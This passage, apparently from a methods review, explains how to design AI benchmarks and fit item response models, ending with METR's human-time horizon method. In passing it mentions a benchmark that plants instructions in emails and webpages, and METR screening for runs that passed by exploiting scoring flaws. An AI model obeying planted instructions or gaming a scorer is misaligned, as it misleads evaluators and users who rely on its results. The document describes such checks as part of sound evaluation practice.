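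In the programming example, the claim might be that a system can modify code it has never seen. The evidence might be that the requested change works and nothing else breaks. The tasks then need unfamiliar codebases, such as private ones written after the system's training ended, along with familiar ones for comparison. An evaluator who began by collecting tasks from public repositories might never notice that the set contained no unfamiliar code.

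Liu, Blodgett and colleagues adapted this framework to AI benchmarks in *ECBD* (2024). They ask designers to describe each choice, justify it and support the justification with evidence. They applied their questions to three well-known language benchmarks, BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM, and found that the designers had often defined the capabilities poorly and left many choices unjustified.

A feature can change what a task measures as well as how hard it is. *How Task Features Impact Evidence From Assessments Embedded in Simulations and Games* (Almond, Kim and colleagues, 2014) lists both among the roles of features in evidence-centred design. If all the unfamiliar codebases were in a rare programming language, the tasks would partly measure knowledge of that language. Evaluators should therefore hold such side features constant or vary them independently of the features under study.

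*IBBench-Light* (2026) tests how AI systems respond to instructions inside emails, webpages and similar material. It crosses each of 12 basic cases with four kinds of source and three ways of embedding the instruction. The wording of the main task and the style of the instruction vary only between cases, so the paper warns that an apparent effect of style could be an effect of the particular case.

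The number of levels to test depends on the shape of effect the evaluator wants to detect. Two levels show only whether difficulty rises or falls between them. In *CogniLoad*, most systems did worst when between 25% and 50% of the statements were relevant and better at both extremes. An experiment with only the lowest and highest levels would have found almost no effect for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which solved 61% of the puzzles at one extreme and 64% at the other.

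The number of combinations in a fully crossed design grows quickly, and ten features with two levels each make 1,024. Evaluators can include every combination when there are few features, or use a carefully chosen fraction if they assume that most interactions are negligible. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) independently varied the languages of the instruction, the content and the required response, giving 27 combinations, and tested 20 systems. The response language accounted for most of the variation. Once it differed from the preceding text, further mismatches between the languages explained little more. A benchmark that compared only all-English tasks with tasks entirely in another language could not have found this.

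A common alternative is a ladder of difficulty levels in which all the features increase together. *Frontier Learning* (2026), which generates puzzles for training AI systems, does this for Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Each level has more numbers, larger numbers and a larger target than the one before. A ladder is convenient for training, but its results can't show which of the three changes affects performance. For another game in the same paper, the generator crosses two features instead.

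### How hard, how many, and who attempts what

Tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for a system give little information about its ability or about the feature weights. If a system passes 99% of the short tasks and 98% of the long ones, measuring the effect of length would take a great many attempts. The feature levels should therefore produce difficulties that cover the range of abilities in the sample, with some overlap between cells.

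Some task generators are tuned to reach a target difficulty. *NOLLI* (2026), which presents a set of English and Korean puzzles, adjusted the generator's settings until a reference system's accuracy fell into a chosen band for each of three tiers, with at least 10 percentage points between neighbouring tiers. *Automating Benchmark Design* (2025) used a language model to choose the settings, and at best came within 1.1 to 1.7 percentage points of the target on medium and hard tasks. Both methods check the difficulty with trial runs. Asking a language model to judge difficulty from the text alone is less reliable. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 1,443 questions from a reading and writing test and found that GPT-5.4 tended to underrate their difficulty.

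Tiers defined by accuracy need care in later analysis because they are based on a particular system's results, so "hard" only means that this system often failed. The generator's settings, rather than these tiers, are the task features that belong in an explanatory response model.

Each cell also needs several tasks. With one task per cell, the analyst can't distinguish an interaction from the residual difficulty of that task. If the residual has a standard deviation of 1, a set of 100 tasks gives the effect of length a standard error of at least 0.2. The interaction between length and familiarity would have a standard error of at least 0.4, and reducing that to 0.2 would take 400 tasks. Many published sets are too small to show moderate interactions, even if they show the main effects clearly.

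The number of tasks per cell matters less when the analyst averages over cells. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used 20 generated tasks for each setting, so a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The nine systems with only 10 *CogniLoad* puzzles per combination each attempted about 280 puzzles at each level of intrinsic difficulty, so the average at each level has a standard error of at most 3 points.

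Ideally every system attempts every task. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) gave all the systems and methods it compared the same sample of tasks, which preserved the source benchmark's distribution of difficulty. If running every system on every task is too expensive, each system should at least get tasks from every cell, and some tasks should be common to all the systems so that their abilities are on one scale. It is a mistake to run the expensive systems on only the short tasks, because the analyst would then have to infer their performance on long tasks entirely from the response model.

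### Removing broken tasks

Errors in the answer key can look like the effect of a feature. Suppose a system solves 90% of both short and long tasks, but the key is wrong for 2% of the short tasks and 10% of the long ones. The system would score about 88% on the short tasks and 81% on the long ones, so length would appear to make tasks harder.

Such errors are common enough to affect rankings. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 8.8% of the tasks in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, are invalid. For one problem, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Removing the invalid tasks moved DeepSeek-R1 from ninth to second among 11 systems.

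In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) use systems' results to look for tasks with wrong answer keys. Stronger systems succeed more often on a sound task, but if the key is wrong, they are marked wrong more often because they more often give the right answer. For each task, Land and Bikel fit one curve in which the chance of success approaches 1 as ability increases and another in which it approaches 0, and check which fits better. They applied this method to the answers of 114 systems on about 19,000 tasks from seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4, after considering the judgments of several strong systems, labeled 95% of the 200 most suspicious tasks as having wrong keys.

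The method can confuse tasks that have a wrong answer key with valid tasks that mislead the best systems. Somebody should read each suspicious task before it is deleted, because automatic deletion would remove some of the most interesting failures. Land and Bikel also found that errors in old benchmarks reappear in newer ones built from them, sometimes in many variants of one task.

### Generating tasks from templates

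Crossed designs need many tasks with specified features, and writing them by hand is slow. Psychometricians have worked since the 1960s on automatic item generation, in which a person writes a template with adjustable parts and a program fills them in. A template for programming tasks might be "In a repository of *n* files, rename a function that is called in *k* places." Psychometricians call the parts that should affect difficulty, here *n* and *k*, "radicals", and the parts that shouldn't, such as the function's name, "incidentals". All the tasks from one template form a task family. *Positioning Generative Artificial Intelligence in STEM Assessment* (2026) explains that the task model in evidence-centred design is such a template.

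A generator can also guarantee that a solution exists. *seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) generates mazes with locked doors by working backwards from the goal and placing each key where the solver can reach it. The AI system being tested reads a list of facts about the maze and must give the sequence of actions that leads to the goal. The designers set the number of locked doors and the proportion of irrelevant facts, but the length of the solution depends on the rest of the construction, so they generate many mazes and select those with the desired length.

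Success fell exponentially with the length of the solution when the size of the maze, the number of keys and the irrelevant facts were held constant. Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate dropped by a factor of *e* for every 86 actions, and that of the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B for every 1.6. Embretson's product rule predicts this pattern if every action has the same chance of success, about 98.8% for Gemini and 54% for Llama. In mazes with solutions of 40 to 60 actions, including as many irrelevant facts as relevant ones cut Gemini's success rate from over 70% to about 20%.

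Not every kind of task is this easy to generate. For *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), several language models proposed over 2,000 games in which a player must discover hidden information by asking questions. The designers wanted games for each combination of four data structures and three kinds of inference. After checks that the games were solvable and had clear rules, 474 remained. (Agent evaluations need a whole working environment for each task, which makes templates more laborious still.)

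### Features that predict difficulty and features that cause it

A feature predicts difficulty if tasks that have it tend to be harder. It causes difficulty if adding it to a task, with everything else unchanged, makes the task harder. The number of words in a mathematics problem may well predict difficulty, because problems with more steps take longer to state. But adding a paragraph of irrelevant description would lengthen a problem without necessarily making it harder.

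A feature only needs to predict performance to be useful for forecasting results on more tasks from the same source. The human completion times that METR collects for its software tasks serve as predictors, since nobody can change how long a task takes people without changing something else about it. Evaluators need to know a feature's causal effect when the mix of tasks changes, as with the long tasks in familiar code, or when a developer wants to know what to improve.

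Evaluators can isolate a feature's effect by changing that feature and holding the others fixed. To measure the effect of familiarity, an evaluator could copy a well-known repository, rename all the files and functions in the copy, and request the same modification in both versions. The two tasks in each pair would have the same subject and length, and share most of their other characteristics. Suppose the residual difficulty has a variance of 1, of which 0.8 comes from characteristics that both versions share. Forty such pairs could then estimate the effect with a standard error of 0.1, while the same precision would require 400 unrelated tasks.

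The causes of difficulty also differ between solvers. *CombEval* (2026) generates counting problems and separately varies the number of objects, number of constraints and depth of reasoning. The numbers of objects and constraints strongly affected how long a conventional solving program took, while depth had a moderate effect. The paper suggests that depth may matter more for language models.

Even a well-controlled experiment may measure only the combined causal effect of several features. The intrinsic difficulty setting in *CogniLoad* adds people, attributes, possible values and conditions together, so the experiment can't show which of them makes the tasks harder. Evaluators can vary these features separately, but some of the resulting tasks will be unnatural. For example, it might be possible to construct a programming task that takes a week in familiar code and requires only one decision,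 but evaluators might learn little from it about work that anyone would assign. Disguising a repository can also leave it with names that no programmer would choose, and the system may fail because of those names.

Interactions between features limit how far an effect carries over to other tasks. If length added nothing in familiar code and 2 units in unfamiliar code, a task set split evenly between the two would give an average effect of 1. In a company where 90% of the tasks involve unfamiliar code, the average effect would be 1.8. In *CogniLoad*, the dip in accuracy at intermediate shares of relevant statements got deeper as intrinsic difficulty rose, and mostly disappeared in the longest puzzles. *CogniLoad*'s regression left out these interactions, so its weights are averages over the levels the researchers chose. In *seqBench*, shuffling the facts had little effect by itself, but could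 hurt performance more when there were also many irrelevant facts.

### Variants that ought to be equally hard

If the recorded features capture what makes a task hard, changing only incidental details should leave a system's results about the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested this on questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that keep the same logic but change the names, ordering or layout. For a family to be kept, at least three out of four people had to solve the original. An audit then removed 115 of the 251 remaining families for reasons such as ambiguity, wrong answers or variants that had changed the task.

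Eighteen systems attempted every question six times. The best five answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a system would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers. By this measure, the same five systems averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind it on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole families.

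Some of this drop is expected because a system has to succeed 16 times in a row. If GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were independent, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give it only a 70% chance of doing so. It did much better than that because its failures were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Its accuracy barely fell, to 97.5%, when it had to answer the same question correctly four times, so almost all of its drop came from differences between variants. Averaged over all 18 systems, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a system never got right, and the other half came from inconsistent answers to the same question.

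People aren't perfectly consistent either. On the original questions, a single person working without tools was right 90.8% of the time. If errors were independent, someone with that accuracy would answer four variants all correctly about 68% of the time. Kelly and colleagues didn't test people on the variants, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether people are more reliable than the best systems on these questions.

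The researchers kept an easy question only if at least one system from a panel had failed it at least once, so the failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use. Most of the 18 systems came out after the questions were written, so the selection is less likely to have favoured some of them over others.

The failures within families suggest that difficulty is hard to predict from a few features. A system that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others, but different systems often failed the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 systems failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three questions together produced 11 failures. The audit had found nothing wrong with that variant. An explanatory response model that gave all four questions the same difficulty would badly misestimate the difficulty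 of that variant, so even variants from one template need their own residuals.

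## Estimating the model from few AI systems and many tasks

A large human exam might have 10,000 test takers and 50 questions, whereas AI benchmarks usually have more questions than models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers 5,255 questions answered by 192 language models, which is a large sample for this field. Psychometricians developed most fitting methods for data with many test takers and few questions, and some of these methods work badly on benchmark data.

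### What each estimate rests on

An evaluator can estimate a task's difficulty only from the systems that attempted it, and a system's ability only from the tasks it attempted. In the Rasch model, the standard error is at least 2/√*N* for a difficulty estimated from *N* systems and at least 2/√*J* for an ability estimated from *J* tasks. With 30 systems and 5,000 tasks, these minimums are 0.37 and 0.03. Simulations in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* show the same scaling for the two-parameter model. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the error in the ability estimates, but the difficulty estimates improve only if more systems attempt the tasks.

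Discrimination is even harder to estimate than difficulty. Suppose 30 systems have abilities spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst knows these abilities exactly. For a task with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, the standard error of the estimated discrimination is about 0.48. The results would therefore be compatible with a task that hardly separates systems and with one that separates them twice as sharply as this task does.

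Errors in the task parameters also carry over to the ability estimates. For 22 systems in the same paper's analysis of MMLU, the typical standard error of an ability estimate within one subject was 0.175 when the calculation treated the task parameters as exact, and 0.239 when it included their uncertainty. The analysis estimated those parameters from over 6,000 leaderboard entries, far more than most evaluators have.

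For feature weights, the limit is the number of distinct tasks, as De Boeck's data showed. Tasks in the same family share part of their residual difficulty, so they count for less than the same number of unrelated tasks. A standard correction, which *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies to language benchmarks, gives the effective number:

$$J_{\text{effective}} = \frac{J}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

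Here *m* is the number of tasks per family and *r* is the share of the residual variance that tasks in a family have in common. If 200 tasks come from 20 families of 10 and *r* is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 36 unrelated tasks. This reduction applies to features that are constant within a family, such as the programming language of a template, but not to features that vary within it, as familiarity did in the paired repositories.

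*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found clusters of similar prompts in every benchmark it examined, but the effect of clustering on uncertainty can be modest. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared language models' research proposals in 200 groups of six related comparisons. Resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27% but did not change the most common ranking of the systems.

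### Related systems as respondents

Response models assume that respondents are independent. People taking an exam in separate seats roughly satisfy this assumption, but AI systems often don't. Many entries on public leaderboards are fine-tuned copies of the same base system, and systems from different developers may have been trained on much of the same text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice questions that both systems in a pair got wrong. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, the two systems chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI systems, the figures were 42% and 13%. Systems agreed more often when they came from the same company, shared a base architecture, or were more accurate. Two related Llama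 systems agreed on 97% of their shared errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed on more than 99%, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

This is only indirect evidence against independence. Unrelated systems will also choose a tempting wrong option, and a response model already allows for questions that most systems fail. Independence fails when related systems share successes and failures beyond what their abilities and the tasks' difficulties predict. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* found such a pattern in MMLU's questions on government and politics. Systems derived from Mistral mostly formed a band separate from other systems with similar average scores, which suggests that they tended to do well on the same questions.

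The correction for task families also works for families of systems. Suppose a leaderboard has 100 entries, made up of 20 versions of each of five base systems, and related systems' results on a task have a correlation of 0.5 after allowing for ability and difficulty. The 100 entries then provide about as much information as 9.5 independent systems. An analyst who treated all 100 as independent might report a standard error of 0.2 for a task's difficulty when the true figure was at least 0.65. The difficulty estimate can also be biased, because a family with many entries pulls it towards the task's difficulty for that family.

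The simplest remedy is to leave out near-copies. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) used only pretrained systems for calibration and excluded fine-tuned, merged and distilled ones. This shrinks an already small sample, but most of the discarded data was redundant. An analyst who keeps related systems can give each family a shared effect in the response model, or resample whole families when calculating standard errors. Repeat runs need similar treatment, and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) weighted them so that each system counted once.

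Developers don't always disclose what a system is based on. *PhyloLM* (2024) borrows a method from population genetics to reconstruct family trees from systems' outputs. It treats each prompt as a gene and the text a system generates next as a variant of that gene, so systems with similar continuations count as close relatives. The trees matched the known families of open systems fairly well.

### Fitting methods and where they mislead

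A task has no finite difficulty estimate if every system passes it or every system fails it, which happens more often when there are few systems. If each of 20 independent systems has a 95% chance of passing a task, all of them will pass it 36% of the time. With 200 such systems, this would almost never happen. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* points out that discrimination also has no finite estimate if a task perfectly divides the stronger systems from the weaker ones, because a steeper curve always fits better.

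Joint maximum likelihood estimates all abilities and task parameters together by choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. With few systems, it exaggerates the differences in their abilities. Suppose systems A and B attempt thousands of tasks, and A passes 73% of the tasks that only one of them passes. Under the Rasch model, this means A's ability is 1 unit higher, but joint maximum likelihood estimates a difference of 2. It places the difficulty of each of these tasks halfway between the two abilities and ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. Adding tasks doesn't reduce the error, because each task adds another unknown difficulty. With 25 systems, the exaggeration falls to about 4%.

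Statisticians call this the incidental parameters problem. It usually arises in the opposite setting, a short exam where each new test taker adds an unknown ability. Paquin and Jain cited that version as their reason for avoiding joint maximum likelihood in their 1,000-system calibration, but with 14,042 questions per system, the bias would probably have been tiny.

Marginal maximum likelihood assumes that the abilities come from some distribution, usually a bell curve, and averages over it. The software then estimates only the task parameters, and the analyst works out each system's ability afterwards. This suits a large sample of students, but an AI sample might consist of 40 small open systems and 10 frontier ones, with almost nothing in between. Forcing a bell curve onto these two groups distorts the estimated distances between them and therefore the estimated task difficulties. *Multidimensional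 Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions* (2026) uses a neural network to learn the shape of the distribution, but 50 systems provide little information about that shape.

For a benchmark, averaging over the tasks often makes more sense. Nguyen and Fithian did this in their joint fit, so they mostly had to estimate the 26 abilities, each from many tasks, instead of 228 separate difficulties.

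Bayesian methods add a prior, a distribution describing which parameter values are plausible before the analyst sees the results. This keeps every estimate finite. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) used bell-shaped priors for this reason. With few systems, however, the prior may largely determine the estimate. Suppose 20 systems of ability 0 all fail a task. If the prior for difficulty is a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable difficulty is 2.1. With a standard deviation of 3, it is 3.8. The same results would therefore give a new system of ability 2 a 47% chance of success under the narrow prior and a 14% chance under the wide one. Such tasks are important because the next generation of systems may be the first to pass them.

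In an explanatory response model with a residual, the task features supply the prior for each task's difficulty. The forecast for a task that no AI system has passed then depends less on an arbitrary choice of prior and more on how well the features predict difficulty, which the analyst can test.

A full Bayesian analysis usually relies on Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws thousands of sets of parameter values in proportion to their plausibility. This is slow when there are tens of thousands of task parameters. Variational inference is much faster. It approximates the distribution of plausible values with the closest match from a simpler family, often a separate bell curve for each parameter. Separate bell curves don't capture correlations between errors in different parameters, so the method tends to underestimate uncertainty. Evaluators often mix methods. For example, *Does Item Response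 Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used variational inference for the one-parameter model, but for the two- and three-parameter models it used the most probable parameter values given the data and a prior.

A newer approach trains two neural networks, one to produce the abilities and the other to produce the task parameters, and feeds their outputs into a response model. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted such a "pseudo-Siamese" network to the results of 12 systems on 41,871 tasks. Twelve pass-or-fail results can form only 4,096 patterns, so on average about ten tasks share each possible pattern, and no fitting method can tell tasks with the same pattern apart from the results alone.

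### Testing the methods by simulation

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested four of these methods on simulated data, where the true abilities and difficulties are known. The methods were marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a pseudo-Siamese network. The researchers generated grids of results under three common response models, using realistic task parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language benchmarks. The distributions included the skewed, clustered and many-peaked shapes that real samples of AI systems can have. Over 18,000 simulated conditions, they checked whether each method could finish and how well it recovered the ranking of the systems, their predicted performance and the characteristics of the tasks.

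The classical methods could become computationally infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that scale to such benchmarks could give unreliable rankings and task parameters when there were few systems or when their abilities did not follow a bell curve. An evaluator with 20 systems and 40,000 tasks may therefore need a scalable method but have too few systems to trust its results.

Even with thousands of tasks, which should determine each ability precisely, the two-parameter model can rank systems unreliably because errors in the estimated discriminations can change the order of systems with similar total scores. The Rasch model does not have this problem. With a small sample of systems, this simpler model may give a better ranking even if its assumptions are less realistic.

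According to Jiang and colleagues, trustworthy use requires adequate sample sizes and diagnostic checks. The sample size needed depends on what is being estimated. For a standard error of 0.2, a Rasch difficulty needs at least 100 independent systems, and the discrimination in the earlier example needs about 170. An evaluator can also simulate a grid of the same size from the fitted model, refit the model to the simulated data, and check how closely the new estimates match the values that generated the data.

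Estimates from real data can worsen abruptly as the number of respondents falls. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, fitted an ordinary two-parameter model to 100 mathematics problems, using nested samples of up to 140 respondents, and measured how far the task parameters were from those in the full sample. For discrimination, the distance was 28.8 with 50 respondents, 5.5 with 75 and 0.9 with 100. The test is optimistic because they chose the 100 most informative problems and the larger samples overlap heavily with the full one. They also counted the same system under two prompts as two respondents, so there were fewer independent systems than respondents.

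### Using the probability of the correct answer

When there are too few systems, an evaluator can try to learn more from each response. A system that gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.55 both get a 1 in the usual grid if they choose their most likely option. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* keeps the probability itself. If *q* is the recorded probability and *P* is the response model's prediction, each response contributes

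$$q \log P + (1-q)\log(1-P)$$

to the quantity that the fit maximises. With *q* equal to 1 or 0, this is the ordinary log-likelihood of a pass or a failure, so systems with probabilities and systems with only right-or-wrong results can share one scale.

A probability is less noisy than a single success or failure with the same average. In simulations with 100 tasks and 100 respondents scored right or wrong, adding 50 respondents scored with probabilities reduced the error in the task parameters slightly more than adding 100 scored right or wrong. But when the initial 100 respondents were scored with probabilities, adding respondents scored right or wrong at first made the estimates worse, because the method weights noisy and precise responses equally.

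The method assumes that a system of given ability has the same average response whether its responses are recorded as probabilities or as right-or-wrong answers. This would be true if a system that assigns 0.6 to the correct option answered correctly 60% of the time. But if the system always answers with its most likely option, it may be correct every time. The paper found this discrepancy in 22 systems that appeared on both HELM, which records right or wrong answers, and the Hugging Face leaderboard, which records probabilities. HELM's results tended to give higher abilities. Converting the probabilities to right-or-wrong answers by taking the top option brought overall accuracy on the two leaderboards much closer.

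More precise responses don't help when a task fails to separate systems. In the same MMLU analysis, 3,697 of the 14,042 questions had an estimated discrimination of zero despite thousands of respondents, which leaves their difficulty undefined. The probabilities are also unavailable for many current systems, either because the developer doesn't release them or the system reasons at length before answering. *Toward a Unified Framework for Data-Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends response models to continuous scores more generally, which could suit tasks with partial credit.

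### Using the length of the reasoning

For systems that reason before answering, Xu and colleagues use the number of tokens of reasoning as a second measurement. Psychometricians have long modelled the time that people take over exam questions in a similar way. The first part of the model is an ordinary two-parameter response model. The second describes the length *T* of system *i*'s reasoning on task *j*:

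$$\log T_{ij} = \omega_j - \varphi_j \tau_i + \text{noise}$$

Here ω is the typical log length for the task, τ is the system's "speed", and φ measures how strongly length on that task depends on speed. Length affects the ability estimate only through ρ, the correlation between ability and speed across systems. In data from more than 80 open systems on four sets of mathematics problems, ρ was strongly negative, so systems with higher ability tended to write longer reasoning.

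If ρ is −0.8, knowing a system's speed exactly reduces the prior variance of its ability by 64%. With the discriminations in the researchers' simulations, 3 to 11 well-chosen problems would give about the same reduction. The gain is useful on a 30-problem competition exam but negligible on a benchmark with thousands of tasks. On 100 competition problems, the average error in predicting held-out answers was 0.183 with reasoning length and 0.269 without it.

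The benefit for task parameters is less clear. With 50 respondents, including length reduced the distance between the estimated discriminations and the full-sample ones from 28.8 to 3.9. But with 75 respondents, the distance was 5.7 with length and 5.5 without it, and the difference was also small in larger samples. Including length seems to have prevented some extreme estimates in the smallest sample without reliably substituting for more systems.

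The model assumes that ability and length have the same relationship in every system. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some systems reason at length and still get hard problems wrong. They also treat systems as independent, and suggest adding a shared prior for each base family. The assumption about length can change a ranking. On a 30-problem exam, one version of Qwen3 solved 15 problems, averaging 5,168 tokens of reasoning, and another solved 14, averaging 5,922. The ordinary response model ranked the first version higher, but the model that includes length ranked the second higher. If evaluators published such rankings, a developer might be able to improve a system's position by making it write more, even if it solved no more problems.

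## Human completion time as the measure of task difficulty

METR measures task difficulty from human performance, which avoids the problem of having too few AI systems. It pays skilled people to attempt each task and uses the logarithm of their completion time as the task's difficulty. It uses an AI system's results only to estimate that system's ability, which it reports in minutes or hours and calls a time horizon. A system's 50% time horizon is the human completion time of tasks that the system has an estimated 50% chance of completing successfully.

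*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method, building on a 2023 proposal by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Horizons are measured in hours of human work. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates with new results.

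### Timing people and running AI systems

The first task set had 170 tasks from three sources. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. Early systems such as GPT-2 would have failed nearly all of these, so METR wrote 66 much shorter tasks, called SWAA, that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One is to identify which of four files is a shell script. Among the longer tasks, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and making a financial program run much faster on a graphics chip takes 8 hours.

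A long task has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system is a better example of a long task because each repair may reveal a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

The people METR times are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems and try to finish as fast as they can. They know the field but have never seen the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. The original study used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

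METR combines the times of the successful attempts with a geometric mean, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and converting back. If three people take 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the geometric mean is 76 minutes, while the ordinary average is 110. A single slow person therefore has less influence. Failed attempts don't count towards the time at all, and on HCAST and RE-Bench only 286 of the 558 attempts succeeded. (Errors in the human times affect the horizons themselves more than their growth: ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for them changed the doubling time by less than 10%.)

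METR had no usable human time for 21 of the original tasks and relied on researchers' estimates. Estimates matter most for the longest tasks. The enlarged set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more, and people had completed timed attempts on only five of those.

Each AI system attempts every task several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's more recent procedure. Before these runs, staff use a separate set of tasks to choose the scaffold, the software that gives the system its tools and manages its steps. Afterwards, they look for runs that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They also check whether the system had enough tokens, to avoid failures like Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the longest *CogniLoad* puzzles.

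Some tasks produce a score instead of a pass or failure, so METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. For an HCAST task, the pass mark is the score that the people were trying to reach. For a RE-Bench problem, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

### The success formula

METR fits one curve for each system. If the system has a 50% horizon *h* and a task takes people time *t*, then

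$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_i(\ln h_i - \ln t_j)}}$$

The slope β determines how quickly the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With ln *h* as the ability and ln *t* as the difficulty, the formula resembles the two-parameter response model, except that the slope belongs to the system instead of the task. It is also a strict version of Fischer's model, because a single feature determines difficulty and there is no residual. The formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian relax this assumption.

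The formula is easier to use as odds:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 1. Its odds of success on a 60-minute task are 120/60, or 2 to 1, which is a two-thirds chance. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, which the system reaches on tasks of 120/4 = 30 minutes. With a slope of 0.5, odds of 4 to 1 require *h*/*t* to be 16, so the 80% horizon is only 7.5 minutes.

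| Human time | Success with slope 1 | Success with slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 67% |
| 60 minutes | 67% | 59% |
| 120 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 33% |

For any success probability *p*, the horizon is

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

These numbers depend on the base of the logarithm, which is often unspecified in published formulas. The examples here use the natural logarithm, and the expression for *t*ₚ, which METR also gives, is correct only for that base. If an analyst had fitted the curve with base-2 logarithms, a reported slope of 1 would mean an 80% horizon of 46 minutes, or 5 minutes with base 10. The 50% horizon is the same in every base.

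Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of about 0.77 to 1. Higher reliability is much harder to measure. In the example, the 99% horizon is 73 seconds with a slope of 1 but less than a second with a slope of 0.5. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the estimate.

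Because each system has its own slope, the ranking of two systems can depend on the chosen success level. A system with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.5 ranks above one with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1. At 80% success, the second system ranks higher because its horizon is 15 minutes and the first system's is 7.5 minutes. Their curves cross at 30 minutes, where both succeed two thirds of the time.

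A system with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length can pass some of them every time and fail others every time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 passed about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks GPT-5 can do. In an explanatory response model, these tasks have similar human times but different residual difficulties, and METR's curve averages over them. A shallow slope may mean that human time is a poor predictor of which tasks are hard for the system, even if the system is quite consistent on any given task.

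### Task families and confidence intervals

The 228 tasks belong to about 80 families, each with between 1 and 20 tasks. To stop the large families from dominating, METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. It then chooses the horizon and slope that maximise

$$\sum_j \frac{1}{\sqrt{m_j}}\Big[s_{ij}\ln P_{ij} + (1-s_{ij})\ln(1-P_{ij})\Big]$$

where *m* is the size of the task's family and *s* is the share of the system's attempts at the task that passed. A family of 16 tasks thus has as much total weight as four unrelated tasks. Under the earlier formula for the effective number of tasks, this would be the right weight if 20% of the residual variance were common to the family. For a family of four, it would be right if the share were a third. The square root is a compromise, since METR doesn't estimate how similar the tasks in each family really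 are.

Until March 2026, METR's software penalized steep slopes, which made all the curves too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

METR calculates confidence intervals with a three-level bootstrap, which simulates drawing a different set of tasks. METR samples task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then samples the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task in the same way, and fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and took the interval from the spread of the resulting horizons.

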